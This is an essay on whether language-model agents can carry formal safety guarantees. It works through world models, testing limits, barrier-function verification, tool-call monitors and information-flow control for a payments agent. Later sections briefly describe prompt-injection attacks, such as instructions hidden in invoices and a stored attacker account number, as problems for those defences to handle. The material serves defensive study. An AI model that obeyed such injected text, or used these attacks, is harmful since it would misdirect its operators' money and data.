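# Whether language-model agents have structure, as physical systems do, that makes safety guarantees possible

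## What a formal safety guarantee claims, and how to list its premises

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system will stay within stated limits, together with a proof or calculation that others can check. Engineers produce such guarantees for aircraft controllers and braking systems. They can do so because physical law limits how fast a speed or temperature can change and which states the machine can reach. Researchers now want comparable guarantees for language-model agents, which are programs built around a large language model (a neural network trained on text) that read instructions, make plans and act through software tools. These agents send emails, edit code and move money in open-ended domains, settings whose possible states, actions and participants nobody can list in advance. No physical law limits how quickly a supplier can change its bank details or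 what a stranger can write in an invoice.

Engineers can guarantee how a brake will perform because physical laws govern its behavior. Software, markets and conversations may have regularities that support similar guarantees about agents, or such guarantees may rest on models of the world that nobody has validated. Someone who receives a guarantee about an agent can judge it only after listing its premises.

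### The parts of a guarantee

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In a language-model agent, the policy is usually a trained neural network, which is too large for anyone to read like ordinary code. A world model is a mathematical description of what follows from the system's actions. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

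*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines these parts into a general framework. It defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together, and sets three criteria. The specification should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should provide a quantitative assurance, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification.

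In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number lies in a permitted range. This calculation depends on reality only through the world model, so a flawless proof about a wrong model still satisfies the formal definition. The only safeguard is the requirement that the model cover all relevant effects, and no calculation inside the model can show that the model meets this requirement.

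To meet that demand, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the model over-approximate reality where feasible. A sound over-approximation includes everything that can happen, and may also include things that can't. For example, a model in which a supplier may send any text is sound, since it covers every real invoice. But the more a model allows, the less anyone can prove in it, and the result may be a vacuous guarantee, which is true but too weak to exclude the harm in question. To build a model that is sound and still narrow enough to be useful, one needs a structural prior, meaning a fact about the domain, known before any test of the system, that limits what can happen in untested cases. For a braking system, the grip of a tyre on the road is such a fact.

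Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which state what causes what and how likely each effect is. People test the generator by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
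- Level 3: human domain experts fully audit the probabilistic causal models, which machine learning may have helped to write.
- Level 4: the models of real-world phenomena come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, this time because the specification covers every possible world.

Levels 0 and 5 both have no model, Level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down, and Level 5 because the guarantee needs no assumptions about the world outside the system.

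The level a project can reach depends on its domain. Engineers have built models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at Level 4 or 5. For systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, they think that building a model entirely by hand may be impossible and that machine learning would have to supply it. They also say that sensors can be modelled more rigorously than social phenomena, which matters for an agent that has no sensors and deals mostly with people.

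Later work treats the world model as an unsolved part of the programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities and says that world models with formal guarantees are still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an agent that learns a predictive model and builds a symbolic abstraction of it for a verifier to analyse. It points to recent methods that measure the error this abstraction introduces. Measuring the error is a real advance, but the measurement may not hold under conditions other than those in which it was made.

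### The payments agent and its six premises

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the company's orders and calls a software tool that sends money from the company's account. It makes 2,000 payments a month, and the firm that sells it guarantees that the chance of any money reaching an unapproved payee over those 2,000 payments is below 1 in 1,000.

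The threshold is a value judgement, so a proof cannot supply it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, compares the choice of an acceptable failure probability with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That limit came out of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. A failure probability of one in 1,000 a month amounts to about 1.2 per cent a year. A company might accept that risk for misdirected invoices of ordinary size but not for the purchase of a building.

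The term "unapproved payee" can also be read in two ways. A payee could be an account number, which the company's own software can inspect, or whoever controls the account. The company cares about who gets the money, so the guarantee has to be read in the second sense. The specification then also concerns banks, suppliers and thieves, and a payment to an account number on the approved list can still violate it, for instance when a fraudster has persuaded a clerk to update the list.

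A formal safety guarantee covers more than the language model. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) argues for evaluating the configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. A model that does well on a benchmark may still be deployed with a tool that moves money, a source of untrusted text and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The guarantee for the payments agent depends on six premises.

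- (a) The checks on tool calls enforce the rules. Every transfer passes through a check that applies the company's rules whatever the language model has written, and no other route leads to the bank.
- (b) The code and its surroundings are as the proof assumes. The company runs the version that the seller verified, with the right settings, on hardware and libraries that work.
- (c) Small changes in an invoice cause small changes in behaviour. Otherwise a reworded line could turn a refusal into a payment, and good conduct on one invoice would be no evidence about the next.
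- (d) Predicted consequences match real ones. Where the world model predicts that a transfer will settle a debt to a certain supplier, it does so.
- (e) Suppliers and fraudsters stay within the modelled behaviour. Whether anyone can model people well enough for this is a matter of dispute.
- (f) Losses stay limited until someone notices. If a payment does go astray, a ceiling on amounts or a delay keeps the damage tolerable.

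Not every guarantee needs all of these premises. A proof that the payment tool refuses every account number missing from a list depends only on premises (a) and (b). It holds whatever the invoices contain, and is an example of a Level 5 guarantee. Premise (c) is needed when the argument relies on the network's own judgement, and premises (d) and (e) are needed when the specification concerns who ends up with the money. A good forecasting record is not enough to establish premise (d). *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

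Premise (f) caps the loss from a failure. Unlike the other five premises, it does not affect the chance that any money goes astray, which is what the guarantee covers. Srivastava writes the expected loss from failures as the product of three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm once the safeguards have acted, and the expected severity of that harm. The seller's guarantee does not cover severity, so a company that accepts it still has to find out how much it could lose in the one month in a thousand when money does go astray.

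### How small the errors have to be

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They answer that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes these beliefs explicit. This is a fair answer, since an explicit assumption is easier to challenge than an unstated one, but the assumption still needs just as much evidence. They therefore also ask that a world model include its own uncertainty, and they show with a simple formula how this uncertainty weakens the guarantee.

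Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and that someone has proved the policy safe in the model over n steps. Then one should expect the policy to be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − e)^n. For the payments agent, n is 2,000 and the target is 0.999:

(1 − e)^2000 ≥ 0.999, which requires e ≤ 1 − 0.999^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0000005.

The world model may therefore be wrong about no more than 5 payments in 10 million. This limit is generous, because it allots the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000 to errors in the world model and leaves nothing for faulty code, a bypassed check or a verifier that itself gives only a probability. Clustered errors don't change the calculation, because the chance of at least one error in the month is at most 2,000 times e, here 1 in 1,000, however the errors depend on one another.

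The obvious way to support such a figure is to run the agent many times and count its errors. If an error has probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, then n trials pass without error with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate consistent with n error-free trials at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 error-free trials, below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and below 5 in 10 million takes about 6 million. The company makes 2,000 payments a month, so that many would take 250 years. A single error would raise the number of trials needed to about 9.5 million.

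A simulator could run 6 million payments much sooner. But a world model determines the consequences of each simulated payment, and the trials were meant to test whether that model is right. Simulation can test how the agent responds to invoices, but not whether the account belonged to the supplier.

The rule of three also depends on conditions that are more likely to hold for machine parts than for fraud. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes clean-run testing as a well-established technique, typical of mechanical and electrical engineering, and notes that the simple version assumes the same probability of failure in every run. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example where that assumption may fail. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening, one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles on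 the same kind of roads. (At 95 per cent confidence, the rule of three supports only an upper limit of three in a million.) But that figure may no longer hold if other drivers get used to these vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them.

Fraudsters adapt on purpose, so a clean record is much less informative than its length suggests. Suppose one trick defeats the agent every time but turns up in only 1 invoice out of 10 million. The chance that it never appears in 6 million trials is about 55 per cent. A certificate based on those trials would be accurate for that mix of invoices, because a trick that rare causes a loss in only one month out of 5,000. If a thief then discovers the trick and uses it once a month, the company loses money every month, even though the agent hasn't changed. The trials bounded how often bad events happened in the sample, but they didn't show what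 the agent does when it meets a new kind of event.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that no earlier session has shown. Ecologists have long faced the same problem when estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a species not yet on their list. The paper's method gives an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester may stop as soon as the bound is low enough. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding agents, which they sorted into 538 categories of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent took 3,045 sessions on average, and the probability required for the payments agent is 200,000 times smaller.

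Li and colleagues state that the method requires test sessions to be independent draws from the conditions of deployment, or to differ from them in a way that the tester knows and can correct for. The method works because the chance of meeting something new can only fall as the list of known failures grows. If that chance could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, they write, the problem would be hopeless, since past sessions would give no information about future ones. A market with fraudsters in it is uncomfortably close to this case. They also note that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from unseen failures when an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm, which is one reason to include a cap on losses among the premises.

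A company of this size therefore cannot establish an error rate of 5 in 10 million through trials alone. It also needs an argument that covers the cases nobody has tried.

### Combining the premises

Good reasons for each premise are not enough unless together they support the overall safety guarantee. The standard tool for this is the assume-guarantee contract. Each component of a system has a contract that states an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it delivers if the assumption holds. If each component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, one can certify the system by certifying its components separately. In the probabilistic version, each guarantee holds with a stated probability.

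*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. Its example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water where needed and leave resting residents alone. A user layer checks the plan against instructions, policy and ethics before the robot observes its surroundings, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An operational layer then checks whether the robot has authority to act in the current state of the world, and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer supervises the robot's movement, in part with barrier functions, which keep a physical state inside a safe region. For the payments agent, the corresponding layers would check whether a batch of payments follows company policy, whether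 the supplier list and the bank connection are in order that day, and whether the transfers look normal as they go out.

If k conditions must all hold, the probability that they do is at least the sum of their separate probabilities minus (k − 1), whether or not the conditions are independent. Bensalem and colleagues give the robot's layers illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the probability for the whole is at least 0.77. If each of the payments agent's six premises holds with probability 0.99, all six hold with probability at least 6 × 0.99 − 5 = 0.94. If the premises were independent, the probability would be only slightly higher, at 0.99 to the sixth power, or 0.941. It would be noticeably higher only if the premises tended to fail on the same occasions, and even then it would be at most 0.99.

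The 1 in 1,000 on the seller's certificate applies only if the premises hold. If the probability that all six hold is 0.94, the probability that they hold and no money goes astray in a given month is about 0.939. The risk of money going astray could therefore be as high as about 6 per cent, some sixty times the advertised figure. For doubts about the premises to add no more than another 1 in 1,000, each premise would need a probability of failure of about 1 in 6,000. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a software configuration, let alone in a model of how suppliers behave.

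Bensalem and colleagues do not claim to know these probabilities for real agents. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, which violates the independence that ordinary estimates need, and layers that rely on the same language model can all fail at once. They describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use. One of the formulas is also wrong as they present it. It adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together to the guaranteed minimum. The sum is a maximum, not the better minimum they say it is, because it overcounts the occasions when all three layers fail. In their own worked example, the supposed minimum is 0.830 and the exact value is 0.826.

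Their main claim, which is stronger than the arithmetic, is that no single layer of checks can certify an agent, because the facts that decide whether it is safe become available at different times. Two runs can have the same user, instructions and plan, while the world is as expected in only one of them. A checker that works before anyone has observed the world receives identical inputs for both runs, so it must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. By the same reasoning, a checker with access to the state of the world but not to how the action unfolds will misjudge some runs that a checker with access to both could judge correctly. They conclude that any adequate design needs at least three stages.

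The step about the two runs is correct, but it rules out only a checker that has to sort safe runs from unsafe ones case by case. A checker can also provide a guarantee by refusing everything that would be unsafe in some possible world, without knowing which world it is in. Bensalem and colleagues concede in an appendix that single-layer certification is not logically impossible, but their requirements for a solution exclude such worst-case bounds, which they say would block too much to be practical. Whether the bounds block too much depends on the domain. Suppose that 1,950 of the company's 2,000 monthly payments go to account numbers already on the approved list. A single check at the payment tool can then refuse all other numbers, in every possible world, and send the remaining 50 payments a month to a human, which most companies could accept.

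In the same example, the argument does have force on the question of whether an account still belongs to the supplier. The check certifies account numbers, but an account's ownership may change after the company has approved its number. No check that uses only the list can detect that change, so the company needs another source of information and some judgement of how far to trust it.

The other half of the argument is harder to test, because Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that checks intent, circumstances and execution in turn as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. No successful single component could then count against the claim, so it is closer to a definition than to an empirical finding. It is still sound advice to keep the boundaries visible, so that an auditor can examine each guarantee separately.

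The two frameworks disagree about worst-case bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative over-approximation wherever it is feasible, while Bensalem and colleagues consider it too coarse for a working agent. Neither view can be right for every domain, because a worst-case bound is useful where some fact about the domain rules out most otherwise possible outcomes. Without such a fact, the bound blocks nearly every action the agent could take.

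## What physical law contributes when a controller is verified

A controller is the part of a machine that sets, many times a second, how hard to brake, steer or push. To prove something about a controller, engineers combine its rule with equations for the machine's motion, and physical law limits what those equations can contain. Limits on energy, limits on the speed of change, and smoothness are each used differently in a proof.

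### Energy, speed limits and smoothness

On a level road, a car with its engine disconnected can't speed up, whatever its software does, because it has no source of extra energy. One reading of its speed therefore gives an upper limit for as long as the road stays level and the engine stays disconnected. Control engineers generalise this idea with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of the machine, zero at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else, and the proof consists in showing that the number keeps falling. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe V as a kind of energy. For a machine observed in steps, they require

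V(next state) − V(current state) ≤ −κ·V(current state), with κ > 0.

If κ is 0.1, V falls by at least a tenth at each step, so less than 1 per cent of it remains after 50 steps. V can be the physical energy or a neural network trained for the purpose, as long as someone proves the inequality for every state in the relevant region, not only for a sample.

Limits on force restrict how fast a physical system's state can change. If a car's tyres and engine can change its speed by at most 10 m/s every second, a car travelling at 20 m/s will be travelling at between 19 and 21 m/s a tenth of a second later. If a controller checks the speed ten times a second, the speed can change by at most 1 m/s between checks. The payments agent's account balance has no such limit, because a single call to the bank can empty the account and a large transfer takes no longer than a small one.

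Physical quantities also tend to vary smoothly, so nearby states have similar futures. A Lipschitz bound L quantifies this smoothness by guaranteeing that moving a function's input by a distance d moves its output by at most L times d. A test at one point then gives information about all the points around it.

### A car that has to stop in time

Suppose an obstacle stands still in front of a car. The car travels at speed v, its brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then reduce its speed by a metres per second every second. To stop in time, it needs a gap of at least

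v·t + v²/(2a).

A car moving at speed v travels v·t during the delay t before its brakes respond, then v²/(2a) while it decelerates at a rate a. The second distance comes from an energy balance, since the work done by the brakes must equal the car's kinetic energy. A car of 1,500 kg at 20 m/s has 300,000 joules of kinetic energy, and a braking force of 12,000 newtons, which slows it at 8 m/s², removes that energy over 25 metres. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car travels another 10 metres before braking, so it needs 35 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres.

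To prove that a controller always leaves enough room, one can turn this formula into a barrier function. This is a function of the state that is non-negative only on safe states and that the dynamics can be shown to keep non-negative. Let d be the gap, and let s be the time that must still pass before the brakes take hold. Until the controller calls for the brakes, s is the full 0.5 seconds. The barrier function is

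h = d − v·s − v²/(2a).

While the car cruises, h falls by v metres every second as the gap closes. Once the controller calls for the brakes, s counts down, which exactly offsets the closing gap, so h stays constant. When the brakes take hold, h stays constant or rises, provided the car decelerates at a rate of at least a. A controller that calls for the brakes before h reaches zero therefore keeps h non-negative until the car has stopped. Since d is never smaller than h, the car doesn't hit the obstacle.

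The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the general condition. In every state where h is non-negative, its rate of change must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h, with α > 0.

This lets h fall while it is positive but not when it is zero. The value of α determines how early the controller must act. With α at 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s may cruise only while h is at least 20 metres, so it must start braking at a gap of 55 metres. With α at 10 per second, it may wait until the gap is 37 metres. A supervisor can check the condition before each command and switch to a backup controller, here full braking, if the command would violate it. The proof then holds even if the main controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

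Reachability analysis approaches the same problem by tracking every state a machine could be in. Suppose the gap is between 60 and 62 metres, the speed is between 19 and 20 m/s, and the car can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the speed must be between 18.2 and 20.2 m/s and the gap between 57.9 and 60.2 metres, rounding outwards. These ranges form a box of possible states, and repeating the calculation from each box gives the next. If no box contains a collision, no collision can happen within the time covered.

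The boxes also contain combinations that can't occur, such as a car that has braked as hard as possible and still travelled the farthest. These errors accumulate, and after many steps a box may include a collision that no real car could have. The analysis then can't show whether the controller is safe. Smaller starting boxes reduce the error but require more computation.

### Covering the states nobody has tested

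When the equations are unknown or too complicated, smoothness alone can still let a finite set of tests cover every state. Suppose a safety score must never fall below zero, has a Lipschitz bound of 10 (it changes by at most 10 per unit of distance between states), and is at least 0.5 at every tested point. Within 0.05 of a tested point, the score can drop by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so it can't become negative. Each test covers an interval 0.1 wide, so ten tests cover a state variable that ranges from 0 to 1. Two such variables need 10 × 10 = 100 tests, and twelve need a trillion, which would take about twelve days at a million tests a second.

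Even this count is optimistic, because it takes the distance between two states to be the largest difference in any one variable. If the Lipschitz bound uses ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of each cell are further from its centre, and the grid has to be finer. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the spacing as twice the covered radius divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. At that spacing, two variables need 225 tests and twelve need about 3 × 10^18, which would take roughly 100,000 years instead of twelve days.

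A larger margin greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If every test gave a score of at least 1, each variable would need half as many points, and in twelve dimensions the total would fall by a factor of 4,096. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this effect by spacing their tests more widely deep inside the safe region, where a barrier condition usually has more slack than at the edge. Their example has only two state variables, but with a margin of 0.01 at the tested points, a uniform grid needs about 2.8 million tests. Dividing the region into 32 bands reduces this to about 274,000, which a laptop checked in 15 seconds.

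Their theorem requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the system's motion. In the example, they estimate the constant by comparing many pairs of states and taking the steepest change they find, which gives only a lower bound. If the motion is steeper somewhere between the sampled states, the tests leave gaps in the cover, but the certificate looks the same. When the equations are known, one can often calculate a true upper bound, so it is worth checking where the Lipschitz constant in such a certificate came from.

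### What current tools can verify

The number of tests grows so quickly because the method uses only a Lipschitz bound. If the equations are known, one can often prove a property for a whole region of states at once. The program alpha-beta-CROWN does this for systems that contain neural networks. The user writes the quantity that must stay positive as a chain of simple operations that includes the machine's equations, the controller and the barrier function. For a given box of states, the program computes a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each operation.

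The ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs x between −1 and 1, the result lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. The program works backwards through the chain, combining such bounds into a single linear lower bound on the whole quantity. The lowest value of a linear function on a box is easy to calculate, and if it is positive, the property holds at every state in the box. If it isn't, the program cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. If a cut narrows the ReLU's inputs to between −1 and 0, or between 0 and 1, the ReLU is a straight line over that range, so bounding it adds no error.

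A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program also searches for counterexamples and reports an inconclusive result if time runs out. According to Li and colleagues, engineers can use the same bounds in training to produce a network that is easier to verify. For a drone moving in two dimensions, verification was five times faster after this training than after training on counterexamples.

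*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar bounds to barrier functions that are neural networks. On one benchmark the method took 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, took 635. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. Of two further benchmarks with a control input, one with two state variables took 5.9 seconds and needed 4,608 regions. The other, a cart with a pole hinged on top, has four state variables, and it took 2,147 seconds and needed 3 million regions.

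Such checks are necessary because a barrier function trained on samples can fail between them. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, and in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) check every piece that meets the boundary of the supposedly safe region. Of the 24 trained barrier functions they tested, 7 failed in this way. The running time rose steeply with the number of state variables. A network with two layers of 12 neurons, for a system with six variables, took about 8,000 times as long to check as one with a single layer of 32 neurons, for a system with two.

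Other results suggest that the number of variables isn't always the main difficulty. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a network so that a training error of zero proves the system safe. They succeeded on all 13 of their benchmarks, which have between two and nine state variables. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. The slowest benchmark has only two variables, but its equations contain an exponential. The one with nine variables took about a second. Their networks are very small, with at most ten neurons in a layer, and a complicated system may need a larger one.

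Larger systems can still be slow to verify. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares three verifiers on six systems. The largest is a SCARA arm, a type of factory robot, with eight state variables. Checks on it took from less than a second to more than 12 hours, depending on the method and the condition.

Random noise makes verification harder. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) finds certificates for noisy systems with three to five state variables, where an earlier method found none. In its case studies, the trained controllers reach their goal and avoid unsafe states with a probability of at least 0.95. Its scaling test uses geometric Brownian motion, an equation that economists also use for share prices. A proof about that equation is equally valid whether the equation is meant to describe a machine or a market, but the two cases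 differ in how much evidence there is that the equation is true.

### Where physical facts run out

The braking proof refers to the real gap, but the controller acts on an estimate of it. If a radar is accurate to within 2 metres, the controller can add 2 metres to the required gap and the proof still holds. A camera is much harder to deal with. Testing every combination of ten values per pixel in a million-pixel image would take at least 10^1,000,000 tests. A verifier can sometimes prove that slight changes to the pixels of one image leave a network's answer unchanged. But no physical law determines which images show a pedestrian, so nobody can write down the property to be proved for all images. A larger required gap also can't make up for a network's failure to detect a pedestrian, as it can for a 2-metre radar error.

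Contact between objects breaks the smoothness assumption. Ren and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are locally Lipschitz, meaning that a finite Lipschitz bound holds around every state. In the usual idealised model of a rigid impact, speed jumps instantly, so no finite bound exists there. This matters little for the car, because collisions lie outside the safe region and the proof doesn't need to cover them. But a robot hand has to touch things to do its job, and a millimetre's difference may determine whether a finger grips a cup or knocks it over. Engineers can model contact as a switch between different sets of equations, but they then have to prove the property across every switch.

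Wear affects the numbers in the equations. Physical law limits a tyre's grip, which sets a maximum for the deceleration a, but the braking proof needs a minimum, which comes from measurement and maintenance. Suppose the proof assumes 8 m/s² and worn brakes deliver only 4. If the controller brakes 35 metres from the obstacle, the car reaches it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Simplified equations create the same risk. The cart in the benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues has no friction between its wheels and the track, so the proof would apply to a real cart only if somebody bounded the effect of that friction.

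Physical law only partly limits what other drivers can do. A car ahead can't stop instantly, because its tyres have limited grip too. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the one in front can brake at no more than 10 m/s², it needs at least 20 metres to stop, so the required gap shrinks from 35 metres to 15. But physics doesn't prevent a driver from pulling out of a side road 5 metres ahead. A car with the same brakes could always stop in time for that only if it drove at no more than about 21 km/h, so a safety guarantee at any higher speed depends on an assumption about how people behave.

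### What a measured bound can do

Sceptics of formal verification in AI safety argue more broadly from such cases that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do, because proofs concern symbol systems and not the world. Their example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that certain internal faults would not cause the lander's software to fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the total risk to computers and software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50 per cent to 40.

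The objection is correct about what a proof establishes. A proof can show that the car stops in time if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², but the brakes have to be tested to establish that they do. The equations don't have to describe the world exactly, however. Nobody can predict how fast a given car will slow on a given road, but the proof requires only a minimum. If the true figure is anywhere from 4 to 9 m/s², a controller that assumes 4 is safe throughout that range, though it must allow 25 metres more road for stopping than one that assumes 8.

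The same reasoning works for disturbances such as gusts and bumps. Li and colleagues give a condition under which a controller is safe against every disturbance up to a stated size. Suppose V would lose a tenth of its value at each step without disturbances, and disturbances add at most 0.5 per step. If V starts at 5 or below, it never rises above 5, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. The proof doesn't require predicting the gusts, only that none of them adds more than 0.5.

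The strength of this reply depends on the specification. For machines that synthesise DNA, the sceptics argue that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. Defenders answer that the proposal was to prove something narrower, for instance that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. For the payments agent, the narrower claim is the one about account numbers.

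A measured bound still needs evidence, and physical premises have an advantage because people have already tested them on many other systems. Conservation of energy has held in every machine that anyone has examined carefully. Tyre makers have measured grip on many tyres and road surfaces, so the engineer of a new car can use their measurements. The engineer's main task is to check that the car resembles the ones already measured, by inspecting its tread and brake pads, and to exclude conditions, such as ice, where the grip figure is known to fail.

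Earlier tests of braking distance also stay relevant because roads and tyres don't change in response to what people learn about them. Tests of an agent that checks invoices can lose their relevance, because a fraudster who learns the agent's rule for recognising genuine invoices can write a fake one that satisfies it.

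## Guarantees that software can enforce whatever the model does

Learning how a list of approved accounts works helps a fraudster much less than learning how an agent recognises genuine invoices. If the payment tool sends money only to accounts on the list, a fraudster can read the tool's code, the list and every weight in the language model, and the tool will still block payments to any other account. The fraudster would have to change the list or the code, or find a way to reach the bank without using the tool.

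Software allows this kind of guarantee because a programming language defines exactly what each instruction does. On working hardware, comparing the same two account numbers gives the same answer every time.

### A check between the agent and its tools

A language model produces text, which has no effect on a bank account until an ordinary program, usually called the harness, reads it and calls a tool. At that point the company can place a reference monitor, a trusted component that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse it. A minimal monitor for the payments agent works as follows:

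1. It reads the account number and the amount from the call.
2. If the number is not on the approved list, it refuses and stops.
3. Otherwise it sends the transfer.

Only step 3 sends money, and the program reaches step 3 only when the account number is on the list, so every transfer goes to a listed number. This proof covers every text that any model could produce, including texts that no test has tried. It needs no Lipschitz bound, because the comparison uses only the account number from the call. It also doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent, the suppliers or the thieves will do.

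A monitor that can only refuse calls can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation becomes definite at some moment. For example, it can enforce "no transfer without approval" by refusing any unapproved transfer. It cannot enforce "the agent eventually pays every valid invoice", which is not a safety property, because refusing calls cannot make the agent pay.

Even a careful review before installation can't always replace the runtime monitor. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail tool whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. The tool comes with a written description that tells the model how to compose the text. One version tells it to use a fixed template, and another tells it to copy a password from its context. The code is identical in both, so a reviewer who examines only the code must either keep the monitor for both or risk a leak. The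 monitor can check the actual text and recipient just before the tool runs.

The full guarantee in the same work does not cover the configuration used in the experiments, so a buyer should ask which configuration a proof covers. The guarantee requires the final version of each call to pass the checks, but the tested configuration may restore a call that one check had blocked, or repair a call without certifying it again. That configuration had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, which is good test evidence but not a proof.

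### Following data from its source

The list check does not examine why the agent is making a payment. Someone can hide an instruction in an invoice telling the model to pay a listed supplier twice, or to email the company's accounts to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the agent follows text that it should only have read as data.

An attack may not need to include an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number, so an agent that follows the user's instructions exactly will pay the attacker.

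Information-flow control addresses both problems by recording where each value came from. It has three parts.

- **Labels.** Each value carries marks that describe its source, for instance U for untrusted and S for secret. Text from an invoice carries U, a salary carries S, and the user's own request carries neither.
- **Propagation.** A value computed from other values carries all their marks. Marks also have to follow decisions. If a program pays sooner when an invoice contains the word "urgent", the payment date depends on the invoice, even though the program copied nothing from it. The system therefore keeps a label for the current position in the program and adds it to whatever the program computes there.
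- **Refusal at sensitive actions.** Each tool has a rule about the marks it accepts. The payment tool could refuse any account number marked U, and the email tool could refuse to send text marked S outside the company.

Nobody can tell which words in a model's context influenced its answer, so the software gives the answer every mark found in the context. Once a model has read an invoice marked U, the software marks everything the model writes as U until someone clears the conversation.

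These rules are meant to secure noninterference, which means that if the inputs to two runs differ only in untrusted data, every result without the mark U is the same in both. If noninterference holds and a payment tool accepts only unmarked values, replacing an honest invoice with a forged one can't change where the money goes or how much the agent sends. For an agent that samples its answers from a language model, the probabilities of the unmarked results must stay the same, rather than the results themselves. Establishing noninterference requires a proof about the program, because the definition compares two runs and a log of a single run can't show what would have happened in the other.

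### CaMeL, FIDES and a leak through a branch not taken

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems published in 2025, apply information-flow control to agents. In CaMeL, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted material such as invoices and returns values, but can't call tools. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and applies a separate policy to each tool. FIDES lets its planner alternate between reasoning and using tools. It keeps a running label for everything the planner has received and checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the arguments. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express finer distinctions than plain labels, but that its security depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly.

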